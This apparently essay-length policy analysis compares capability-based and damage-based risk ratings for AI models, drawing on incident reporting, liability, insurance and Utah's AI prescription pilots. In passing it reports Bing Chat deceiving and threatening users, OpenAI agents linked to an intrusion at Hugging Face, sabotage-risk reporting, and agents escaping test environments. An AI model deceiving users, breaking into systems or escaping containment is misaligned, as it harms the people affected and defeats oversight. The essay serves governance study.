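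Collingridge advised preferring choices that people can correct later. For AI, that favours gradual releases and models that a developer can withdraw. It counts against publishing the weights of a model whose dangers nobody understands yet, and against putting a model in charge of a hospital's power supply before the staff have a way to take over.

Some people in the debate over AI regulation want strong evidence before governments act. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should create new rules only once they understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems.

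Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is essential but think that setting too high a standard for it would be self-defeating. The available evidence is incomplete in ways that favour inaction, because companies choose what to disclose, some effects are hard to study, and unprecedented harms have no record. They also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' use of scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. The comparison is a good reason to check who is asking for delay, but people without a financial interest can also reasonably worry about badly designed laws.

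Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, for example by banning a use. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to assess risks, document their safeguards or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing substantive rules, but they consider it a reason not to postpone process rules, because these produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 process measures. When they compared Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the United States in February 2025, only the EU had enacted a full requirement to report incidents. California and New York have since passed their own.

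One article that Casper and colleagues criticized, published in 2024 by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, argued that governments should hold evidence of risk to a high standard if they adopt "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues thought its proposed milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, were too vague for a government to know when it could act. They also criticized the article for not disclosing that five of its authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect.

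The two sides still share some ground, since neither asks governments to wait for a disaster before gathering information. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Bommasani and largely the same group argued that evidence should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani, Singer and colleagues accepted modelling, simulations and adversarial tests as evidence alongside observed harm, and recommended a system for reporting adverse events.

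They still disagree about how much evidence should justify a burdensome restriction. A damage-based threshold is an unusually strict standard, since even a successful test attack on realistic software wouldn't count. Someone can believe in evidence-based policy and still reject such a threshold. The argument for waiting is stronger when the only evidence is a speculative scenario that nobody has managed to test.

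Casper and colleagues are probably too confident that process rules have negligible disadvantages. They answer the objection that such rules lead to overreach by saying that any later restrictions would depend on people acting on the evidence. But in 2026, soon after a voluntary arrangement for showing new models to the US government, GPT-5.6 had a limited release at the government's request, with little public explanation. Process rules may produce good evidence without ensuring that officials use it or that anyone else can see it.

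### How much time can near misses save?

A near miss can reveal a danger before anyone suffers serious harm, but people still have to notice it, find the cause and act. In the invented 12-month case, a near miss at the end of the adoption stage would remove the three months spent waiting for harm. The other stages would still take nine months, and a capability that doubles every four months would grow by a factor of 4.8 in that time, compared with 8 over the full 12 months. If the near miss happened on the day of release and the later stages took as long as before, they would take six months, and the capability would grow by a factor of 2.8.

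Counting near misses saves more time when serious harm is rare. Suppose a kind of system causes serious harm once every 24 months on average, and near misses are ten times as common. The first near miss would occur after about 2.4 months, almost 22 months before the first serious harm. But near misses have no victims to report them. If people record only one in ten, the first recorded near miss takes 24 months on average, as long as the first serious harm. Automatic monitoring can raise the share recorded, and so can rules that protect people who report mistakes.

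Outsiders may learn very little even from a recorded near miss. Soon after Microsoft announced its Bing Chat assistant in February 2023, users found that it sometimes deceived and threatened them. Nobody came to serious harm, because it could do little more than write text. The incident was a good opportunity to learn how such behaviour arises before companies built more powerful agents. Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft fixed the immediate problems but never published a report on the technical and organisational decisions behind them.

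People can also mistake a near miss for proof that a system is robust. On several shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster, hot gas damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The seals held each time, and NASA kept flying. Similarly, OpenAI had warnings weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, but staff let the test continue.

Some dangers may produce no near misses that investigators can detect. An attacker might try to make a pathogen at home, fail because a chatbot gave bad advice, and give up without leaving any sign that investigators would recognize, especially if the model runs on a private computer.

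## What behaviour does each kind of rating reward?

A damage-based rating gives developers a reason both to prevent harm and to hide it. A capability threshold encourages them to prepare before release, but they can avoid that work by testing a model weakly or by moving the threshold when a model approaches it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened commitments that were becoming hard to keep. They have also sometimes rated their models as more dangerous than they could prove them to be.

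### Preventing harm or hiding it

If a model's tier depends only on the harm it has done, its developer can keep the tier low by blocking misuse, releasing the model gradually and telling software makers about flaws before criminals find them. The developer can also make the model more capable without raising its tier, as long as the extra ability does no harm. A model that could break into any bank's systems, but was used to do so only when banks asked for a test of their security, would stay in the lowest tier.

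Under a rating based on observed damage, a developer can also keep its tier low by hiding harm. Suppose two developers' models each contribute to 100 break-ins a year. One developer keeps its logs for two years, and investigators trace 60 break-ins to its model. The other deletes its logs after a day, so investigators trace only 5 and its model looks twelve times safer. Publishing the model's weights would leave even less evidence, because the developer would have no logs of how other people use it.

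A hacker stole internal messages from OpenAI in early 2023, but the public didn't learn of it until 2024. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* mentions the theft as one reason to want a public record of the company's security incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion a day after connecting it to its own agents. A damage-based rating would have penalized OpenAI for disclosing its role in the 2026 intrusion but not for staying silent about the 2023 theft. However, Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, so OpenAI may have expected its role to become public anyway.

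Damage-based ratings also do little to discourage harm that appears late. A developer that replaces its models every six months loses almost nothing if a model is moved to a higher tier after a year, unless the old model's record also counts towards the new model's rating.

### What a careless developer can expect to pay

Economists have studied similar incentives in accident law. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared making people pay for accidents afterwards with regulating their safety in advance. The better choice depends on four things:

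- how much the people taking the risk know about it, compared with the regulator
- whether they could pay for all the harm they might do
- whether they might never face a lawsuit
- how much each system costs to run.

Differences in knowledge and enforcement costs often favour liability. AI developers usually know more about their models than officials do. Shavell (2012) also shows, in a simplified model, that a rule applied only after harm is cheaper to enforce than one that officials must check whether or not harm occurs. If 500 models cause ten serious incidents a year, rating by damage means investigating ten incidents instead of testing 500 models.

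The other two considerations count against liability. Suppose a firm with $2 billion in assets causes $10 billion of harm, and there is a 50% chance that a court holds it responsible. The firm cannot pay more than it has, so:

expected payment = 50% × $2 billion = $1 billion

The firm expects to pay a tenth of the harm. Suppose it has a 10% chance of causing this accident in the coming year and could halve that chance by spending $300 million on safeguards. The safeguards would prevent 5% × $10 billion = $500 million of expected harm, so they are worth buying. But they would save the firm only 5% × $1 billion = $50 million, so a firm that cared only about money would not buy them.

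Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* distinguishes between limited assets, which cap what a firm pays, and the chance of escaping responsibility, which reduces its expected payment in proportion. The cap is more worrying for catastrophes. A firm with $2 billion in assets loses the same amount whether the harm is $3 billion or $300 billion, so it has no financial reason to stop a disaster from growing past $2 billion. A 50% chance of escape leaves half the incentive in place, however large the harm.

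Like a fine, a rating can cost a developer only a limited amount. A higher tier costs it at most the income from the restricted models, and nothing if nobody traces the harm. The largest AI companies could pay for most accidents, but none could pay for a pandemic, and a small company that retrains an open-weight model could go bankrupt instead of paying.

### Testing weakly

A capability threshold makes a developer do safety work before anyone is harmed. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, believes that the earlier version made the company's models much harder to misuse for chemical and biological weapons. The work required help from many teams with other priorities, and they cooperated because the company had publicly declared the goal.

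A developer usually runs the tests that decide how much safety work it must do. Suppose a model solves a typical hacking problem on 20% of its attempts, and a score of 50% would put it in a higher tier. If evaluators allow one attempt per problem, the model scores about 20%. If they allow ten and count a problem as solved when any attempt succeeds, it scores 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The model's tier then depends on how many attempts the evaluators allow, which few outsiders would notice.

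Developers can run weak tests without bad intentions. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason step by step. It thought the effect on its results was probably small. In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI promised to test versions of its models that had extra training for misuse and to have independent auditors check the results. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* accuses the company of ignoring both promises and of rushing some tests to avoid delaying releases. The paper recommends a safety buffer, an allowance for abilities that better elicitation might reveal. OpenAI treats its scores as a lower bound on what a model can do, but its policy does not specify a buffer.

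Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognize an official emissions test and cut pollution during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Independent researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions during ordinary driving.

Under a capability threshold, a developer may also get little credit for good safeguards. Astra kept its Critical rating after OpenAI added safeguards, although they did allow OpenAI to release the model. If customers or regulators looked only at the tier, a developer could improve its standing with them only by making the model less capable, even at tasks that help defenders.

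### When honesty is expensive

Suppose a developer has promised to pause if a model crosses a threshold, and a pause would cost $5 billion. If the developer hides a result showing that the model crossed it, there is a 20% chance that someone finds out, which would cost the developer $8 billion in penalties and lost business. The expected cost of hiding the result is 20% × $8 billion = $1.6 billion, which is less than the cost of pausing.

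Honesty would be cheaper than hiding the result if crossing the threshold required only $500 million of safeguards, or if the chance of discovery rose above 62.5%, which would push the expected cost of hiding above $5 billion. Legal penalties alone are currently unlikely to make honesty cheaper, since California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

### Commitments that companies loosened

Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons for each of the changes below, but each change also made the company's life easier.

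| Date | Change | Company's reason | How it also suited the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic tests every six months instead of three, and drops a fixed safety buffer | Frequent testing left less time to improve the tests, and nobody could estimate the buffer reliably | It had just missed the old deadline by three days |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion | The risk needs society-wide solutions and does not fit OpenAI's definition of severe harm | Several models had reached Medium, the highest level that OpenAI allowed itself to release |
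| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself weaker safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones | The rival's release would limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could reduce the risk | It could keep up with less careful rivals |
| May 2025 | Anthropic no longer requires its current security standard to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse was likelier through a jailbreak | It first had to meet the standard eight days later |
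| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its implied promise to pause | A pause by one company could leave less careful ones in the lead | It thought its models might soon reach levels that would require a pause |

The timing of a change is better evidence of a company's motives than the last column, which proves little alone because almost any loosened commitment suits the company that made it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing it would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one.

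Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy for about a year, although the timing looks convenient. Anthropic had also just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, even though it did not think the model had crossed the old threshold. A company trying to escape scrutiny would probably not have published that report.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic described its earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The commitment always had an exception, which in 2023 covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a catastrophe. The 2024 version also let Anthropic relax its safeguards if another company was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protection.

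In its 2026 policy, Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on all developers. If the careful ones stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore turned its most demanding requirements, including protection against theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry.

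Karnofsky acknowledged that declaring a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have forced a pause that badly damaged Anthropic, so employees were under great pressure to find that it had not. He did not think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. There was also a long "grey zone" in which Anthropic could neither show that the risk was low nor convince others that it was high, so a company that paused alone during that time might only look alarmist.

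In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund say the change worried them at first but that they came to view it more favourably. They thought that under the old policy Anthropic would probably have used the exception instead of pausing, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little to the existing danger. They thought it was better to drop the promise openly and publish regular risk assessments. But they still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and worried that other companies would weaken their promises without becoming more transparent.

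*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is much more critical. The old policy was supposed to bind Anthropic, so that it would have to either keep a burdensome promise or admit breaking it. The new one asks for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong. Anthropic promises to delay a very capable model if the company has a clear lead, or to match its competitors if all of them have strong safeguards. It promises neither if a close competitor has weak safeguards, which the critique describes as the most likely case.

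Karnofsky is probably right that the old promise distorted Anthropic's judgment. However, the rewrite mainly made it easier for Anthropic to be honest, and did less to help others detect when it isn't. Outside review is required only if Anthropic removes important information from a public report on its most capable models, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one.

Anthropic has made progress on some of its new, non-binding goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early. The system had to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic rewards for finding such weaknesses. This is encouraging, though Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result.

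Williams and Freund also argued that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since proposed principles for AI legislation.

### OpenAI, persuasion and rival companies

OpenAI's original framework tracked persuasion alongside dangers such as cyberattacks. In April 2025, *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced that OpenAI would instead handle persuasion by restricting political campaigning and lobbying with its tools and by investigating misuse. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm. This follows from OpenAI's own definition of severe harm, which counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, so a stolen election might not qualify.

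*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) includes reactions to the update. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as AI systems approached them. A safety researcher with no ties to OpenAI defended the decision, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release.

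Later experiments partly support OpenAI's position, because AI persuasion had a much smaller effect in everyday use than in tests. Regulation has brought some of the category back. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework that has tiers for harmful manipulation and explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU.

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute responded to the clause on rivals' releases by warning of an accelerating race to the bottom. OpenAI's conditions for using the clause, including its promise to remain more protective than the rival, should slow such a race. But if several companies adopted the same clause, the least careful one could still lower the standard for all of them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* nevertheless welcomes the clause, because it might make OpenAI more willing to admit that its safeguards are inadequate.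 Karnofsky similarly argues for making honesty easier.

### Companies that rated their own models upwards

In May 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards because the company could no longer make a good case that the model would not help amateurs build weapons. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. That July, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

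These decisions cost the companies some money and annoyed some customers, but both products went on sale. Astra's Critical rating cost OpenAI more, because it paused some of its work to tighten security. That rating is stronger evidence that a company will sometimes act against its immediate interests, even if the Hugging Face intrusion had already given OpenAI other reasons to be careful.

Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research is harder to interpret. Karnofsky's argument would lead us to expect it, but Anthropic might have had other reasons for making it. Zinner notes that the previous version of the company's share prospectus had already warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Investors may like to hear that a company's research is accelerating, and they can sue if a prospectus leaves out something important. Under the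 2026 policy, Anthropic did not have to stop when it met the threshold.

### How aviation got people to report mistakes

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

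The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots and controllers were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. In 1976, NASA took over the reports through its Aviation Safety Reporting System, which removes names before sharing the findings. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this does not apply to crimes or accidents. Monthly reports have risen from about 400 in the early years to more than 8,000, though growing air traffic and easier filing account for part of the increase.

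Denmark provides clearer evidence because its rules changed suddenly. In 2001 it made reporting compulsory for aviation staff, but also confidential and largely free from punishment. Air traffic controllers reported about 15 cases of aircraft flying too close together in the year before the change and 40 to 50 in the year after, along with more than 900 other problems. They had probably been reporting only about a third of these cases before, since flying had almost certainly not become three times as dangerous. It is much harder to show how many accidents the extra reports prevented, because aircraft and training were improving at the same time.

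A similar system for AI would have to keep reports separate from ratings. If a report of a near miss could move a model to a higher tier, its developer would have the same reason to stay silent as a pilot who expected a fine. Nobody could use fully anonymous reports to rate a particular model, but they would still be useful for finding common weaknesses and deciding what to test.

### How many drug reactions go unreported?

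Drug regulators also depend on reports, and most of the harm goes unreported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reported reactions with better estimates of the true number. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

That range would be a serious problem for a damage-based rating. Suppose two drugs each harm 1,000 people. If 82% of cases go unreported for the first drug and 98% for the second, regulators receive 180 reports about the first and 20 about the second. The first then looks nine times as dangerous, although both did the same harm.

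Many reports are missing because doctors are busy or unsure what caused a reaction, and in some countries they have no legal duty to report. Manufacturers do have a legal duty, and in the United States they must report serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days of learning about them. Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015) examined about 1.6 million such reports and found that roughly 10% were late. Reports were more likely to be late if the patient had died. Deaths may take longer to investigate, but companies also have the most to lose from reporting them.

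A legal duty to report harm helps, but it works poorly if nobody else can discover the harm. Drug regulators now also search insurance claims and medical records for reactions that nobody reported.

### Which remedies would work for AI?

Outside auditors can help with both weak tests and hidden incidents, if they are not controlled by the companies they audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported false readings just below the legal limit. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

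AI companies have adopted only some of these protections. Anthropic still selects its own reviewers, although its policy bars those with a financial interest in the company and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. When METR reviewed Anthropic's work on automated research, the company could remove confidential information from the published review, but METR could disclose any removal and whether it affected the findings. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators would also report incidents, so Anthropic would find it harder to keep one secret.

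Employees may know about a weak test or hidden incident long before an auditor does. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing their shares. California's SB 53 now protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report certain dangers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. Under its policy, Anthropic promises employees protection from retaliation and gives at least 200 of them the full text of its risk reports, which makes it harder to hide what the company has left out.

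Mandatory logs would remove the advantage a developer gains from keeping poor records. Airlines cannot avoid blame by flying without a flight recorder, because the law requires one. A similar rule for AI could require developers to keep records of what agents do for a minimum time. It would have to protect users' privacy, and it would not help with open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

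Insurance could help with harm that a developer cannot afford to pay for. Shavell (2005) analyses rules that require people to have a minimum amount of assets or liability insurance before they do something risky. In the earlier example, the firm with $2 billion in assets refused to spend $300 million on safeguards. If it had to insure against the full $10 billion, and its premium accurately reflected the risk, its choices would look like this:

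| Situation | Expected payment after an accident | Expected saving from the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Investigators always identify the firm | $2 billion | $100 million |
| Full insurance | $5 billion | $250 million |
| Full insurance, and investigators always identify the firm | $10 billion | $500 million |

The firm would buy the safeguards only with both full insurance and reliable attribution. Insurance also works only if the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one. If both pay the same premium, neither saves money by being careful. Insurers would therefore need good tests and incident records, the same information that developers have reasons to withhold.

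Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* finds that society generally does better using both. The US nuclear industry has both. Regulators inspect the plants, and each operator must buy insurance and, after a serious accident at another plant, contribute to a shared fund. The contribution can exceed $150 million per reactor, so every operator has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants. But the insurance and the fund together cover only about $16 billion, far less than the worst AI disasters could cost.

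## How can capability tests and damage records be combined in one rating?

Drug regulators and insurers already use both kinds of evidence. They judge a medicine or a customer in advance, then revise the judgment as results come in. Utah is trying the same approach with AI systems that prescribe medicines.

### Medicines before and after approval

Before selling a new medicine, a company must run trials to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. The largest of these trials usually involve a few hundred to 3,000 people. If none of 3,000 people has a particular reaction, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on its probability. Among a million patients, about 1,000 could still have the reaction, so regulators keep looking for harm after approval. In the EU, the leaflet for a medicine with a new active ingredient carries a black triangle, usually for five years, to show that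 regulators are watching the medicine especially closely.

Reports from doctors and patients, studies of medical records and new trials can all lead a regulator to change a drug's status. The mildest change is a new warning on the label. The regulator can also demand more research, limit who may prescribe the drug, or withdraw its approval. It can loosen restrictions too. Americans have been able to buy the allergy drug loratadine without a prescription since 2002, after nine years of prescription use.

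In 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration required its most serious type of warning on varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, after reports of suicidal thoughts and other psychiatric problems. But people who quit smoking often have such problems anyway, so the reports alone could not show whether the drug caused them. The agency removed the warning in 2016, after a controlled trial of about 8,000 people compared varenicline with other treatments and a placebo and found no significant increase in these problems.

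Reports work badly when the harm looks like an ordinary illness. A doctor whose older patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller. Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, had been on the market for five years when its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among people taking it as among those taking a placebo.

Old evidence is less reliable for AI than for medicine, for two reasons. Developers often change the model behind an AI product, whereas a tablet has the same active ingredient as the ones tested in the trial. Attackers also search for ways to misuse AI, while patients don't try to make a medicine dangerous.

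### How insurers adjust a premium

Insurers have to set a price for a new customer before they know how many claims that customer will make. *ABCs of Experience Rating*, from the National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI), describes how 39 US jurisdictions handle this for insurance against injuries at work. NCCI calculates the ratings.

An employer starts with the average rate for its class of business, so a roofing firm pays more per dollar of wages than an office. NCCI then calculates a multiplier by comparing the employer's own losses, usually over three years, with those of similar employers. If the premium at the class rate is $100,000, an employer with a multiplier of 0.8 pays $80,000 and one with a multiplier of 1.3 pays $130,000. A new business has no record, so its multiplier is 1.

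NCCI has had to decide whether to give more weight to the number of accidents or to their cost, a question that would also come up in an AI rating. Suppose one employer has a single $50,000 injury and a similar employer has ten $5,000 injuries. NCCI expects the employer with ten injuries to cost more in future, because any of them could have been much worse. It therefore gives extra weight to the first part of each loss, up to $18,000 in most states. This part totals $18,000 for the employer with one injury and $50,000 for the employer with ten.

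NCCI also ignores the part of a loss above a limit, because huge losses depend so much on luck that including them in full makes its predictions worse. In one of its examples, a $500,000 loss counts as $250,000. The limit makes sense for pricing ordinary injuries, but an AI rating that used one would leave out most of the damage from a catastrophe, even if it predicted ordinary harm well.

Claims that involve only medical costs count at 30% of their value in most states, so a $20,000 claim counts as $6,000. The discount gives employers less reason to hide injuries by paying for treatment themselves. An AI rating could similarly discount minor incidents that developers report themselves.

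The system is slow. A rating that takes effect in January 2021 generally uses policies that began in 2017, 2018 and 2019, so even the newest injuries are at least a year old. The delay matters little for a roofing firm that does much the same work every year, but many AI models would be out of use before their damage records affected a rating.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), it offers only treatments for the skin, does not cover severe acne, and must choose from a list of preapproved options. Oversight loosens as the system gains experience:

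| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Review every decision afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Check a weekly sample |

The company describes the checks slightly differently. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), it told patients that two physicians would approve each prescription in the first stage and that the final sample would be 10% of prescriptions each month. Physicians will also review every case that involves a side effect.

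To move to the next stage, the system must treat enough patients and meet the other conditions ABC News lists: 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. The first stage must also last at least four weeks, and the second at least eight.

The 95% target is useful because disagreements between the system and physicians are common enough to count. Serious injuries from acne cream are so rare that finding none among 100 patients would show very little. But even the agreement rate is uncertain after only 100 prescriptions. A system that agrees with physicians 93% of the time in the long run would still have about a 29% chance of reaching 95% on its first 100.

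The final sample can easily miss rare mistakes. If the system makes one dangerous error in 1,000 prescriptions, a 10% sample has a 10% chance of including it. By that stage the state depends more on patients to report harm.

Another Utah pilot, in which the company Legion's chatbot renews some psychiatric prescriptions, has stricter targets. Clinicians review the first 250 requests in advance and must agree with the chatbot more than 98% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, with a target of 99%. Legion moves to samples and post-incident audits only after both stages. Raising the target makes sense because mistakes in later stages can reach patients before a clinician sees them.

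In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state immediately suspend an earlier pilot of this kind, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The board objected that nobody had consulted it before the pilot went ahead. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a physician was still approving every renewal. They added that other medical professionals had reviewed the plan and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety targets.

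Acne treatment suits this approach because patients can report most problems and physicians can usually correct them. But a pilot could not let 100 people try to make a biological weapon to test whether a model will help them.

### Calculating a combined rate

Insurers have long had a formula for combining a class average with a customer's own record. The actuarial textbook chapter *Chapter 18 Credibility and Bonus-Malus* traces the idea to papers by Mowbray in 1914 and Whitney in 1918. In the notation of *Chapter 9 Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, it is:

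R = Z × X + (1 − Z) × M

M is the average for the class, X is the customer's own record, and R is the combined estimate. Z is the weight on the customer's record, from 0 to 1. For AI, M could be the incident rate that evaluators predict from capability tests and what they know about safeguards and users.

Suppose evaluators predict that a new assistant will cause 0.5 incidents per unit of exposure, where one unit is a million conversations. They are unsure, and they decide that the prediction is worth 4 units of evidence. In other words, they give it as much weight as if they had already watched 4 million conversations and seen two incidents. After *t* more units with *n* incidents, the combined rate is:

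rate = (2 + *n*) ÷ (4 + *t*)

This is a weighted average. The weight on the observed rate, *n*/*t*, is *t*/(*t* + 4), and the prediction gets the rest.

| Further exposure | Incidents | Observed rate | Weight on observed rate | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | 0% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 50% | 0.625 |
| 36 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0.05 |
| 36 | 27 | 0.75 | 90% | 0.725 |

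After 4 more units, the prediction and the record count equally. If there were three incidents in those units, the observed rate is 0.75 per unit. Averaging it with the predicted rate of 0.5 gives 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625. After 36 units, the original prediction has little effect.

Evaluators should calculate the figure of 4 rather than choose it arbitrarily. If incidents occur independently at a steady rate, the right figure is the predicted rate divided by the variance of the true rates among systems with the same test results. With a predicted rate of 0.5, a figure of 4 implies a variance of 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.125, or a standard deviation of about 0.35. If tests were better predictors and the standard deviation were only 0.1, the prediction would count as 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50 units. Evaluators could estimate the variance from the records of earlier systems. They would probably give cybersecurity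 tests more weight than persuasion tests, which have been poorer predictors of real effects.

Missing reports make a clean record weaker evidence of safety. If only a share *s* of incidents is recorded, *t* units of exposure count as *s* × *t*. With every incident on record, 4 clean units lower the estimated rate from 0.5 to 0.25. If 94% of incidents go unreported, the median figure in studies of drug reactions, the same 4 units lower it only to 2 ÷ 4.24, or about 0.47.

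An update to the model has a similar effect. If evaluators give experience with the old version a quarter of the weight of experience with the new one, 36 clean units from the old version count as 9, and the new version starts at 2 ÷ 13, or about 0.15, instead of 0.05.

### Why experience counts for little with catastrophes

Suppose evaluators estimate the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 per model-year. If they again give their estimate the same weight as two observed events, it counts as 20,000 model-years of observation. A hundred model-years without a catastrophe then have a weight of 100 ÷ 20,100, or 0.5%. The combined rate is therefore almost identical to the original estimate, which determines the tier.

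Someone might object that nobody could be that sure of such an estimate. Suppose it is worth only 1,000 model-years of evidence, so the true rate could easily be several times higher. A hundred model-years without a catastrophe would then have a weight of 9% and lower the estimate only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 11,000. One catastrophe in that time would raise it to 1 in 1,000, but too late to prevent the harm.

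Near misses can help estimate the rate of catastrophes, which is the rate of near misses multiplied by the expected number of catastrophes per near miss. A year of records may be enough to estimate how often agents escape their test environments, but it will not show what share of those escapes would end in catastrophe. Evaluators would have to estimate this share from tests and judgment.

### Two systems under four designs

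A rating body could turn these estimates into tiers in several ways. Take two invented systems and tiers from 1 (lowest) to 4:

- A security model can break into well-defended networks in tests, so its capability puts it in tier 4. It has 200 vetted users and no incidents after a year.
- A health chatbot shows no dangerous skills in tests, so its capability puts it in tier 1. It has 20 million users, and investigators confirm that its bad advice put 40 people in hospital during the year.

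Damage alone would put the security model in the lowest tier, and capability alone would put the chatbot there. Suppose instead that the body uses both. Ten confirmed serious incidents in a year raise a tier by one level and 30 raise it by two. In the one design that allows it, every 10 million user-days without an incident lower the tier by one level. (A user-day is one person using the system on one day.)

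| Design | Security model | Health chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Raise-only: capability sets the tier, and incidents can only raise it | 4 | 3 |
| Two-way: incidents can raise the tier, and enough clean use can lower it | 4, since it has at most 73,000 user-days | 3 |
| Separate scales: the body publishes capability and harm side by side | Capability 4, harm unknown | Capability 1, harm 3 |
| Split by harm: damage decides for frequent harms, capability for catastrophic ones | Catastrophic 4, frequent unknown | Catastrophic 1, frequent 3 |

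All four designs produce sensible ratings in the first year, but their ratings differ when the developer opens the security model to a million daily users. After 30 days without an incident, the two-way design would have lowered the model from tier 4 to tier 1, although it could still break into the same networks. The other three designs would keep its capability rating at 4.

### Weak points and possible fixes

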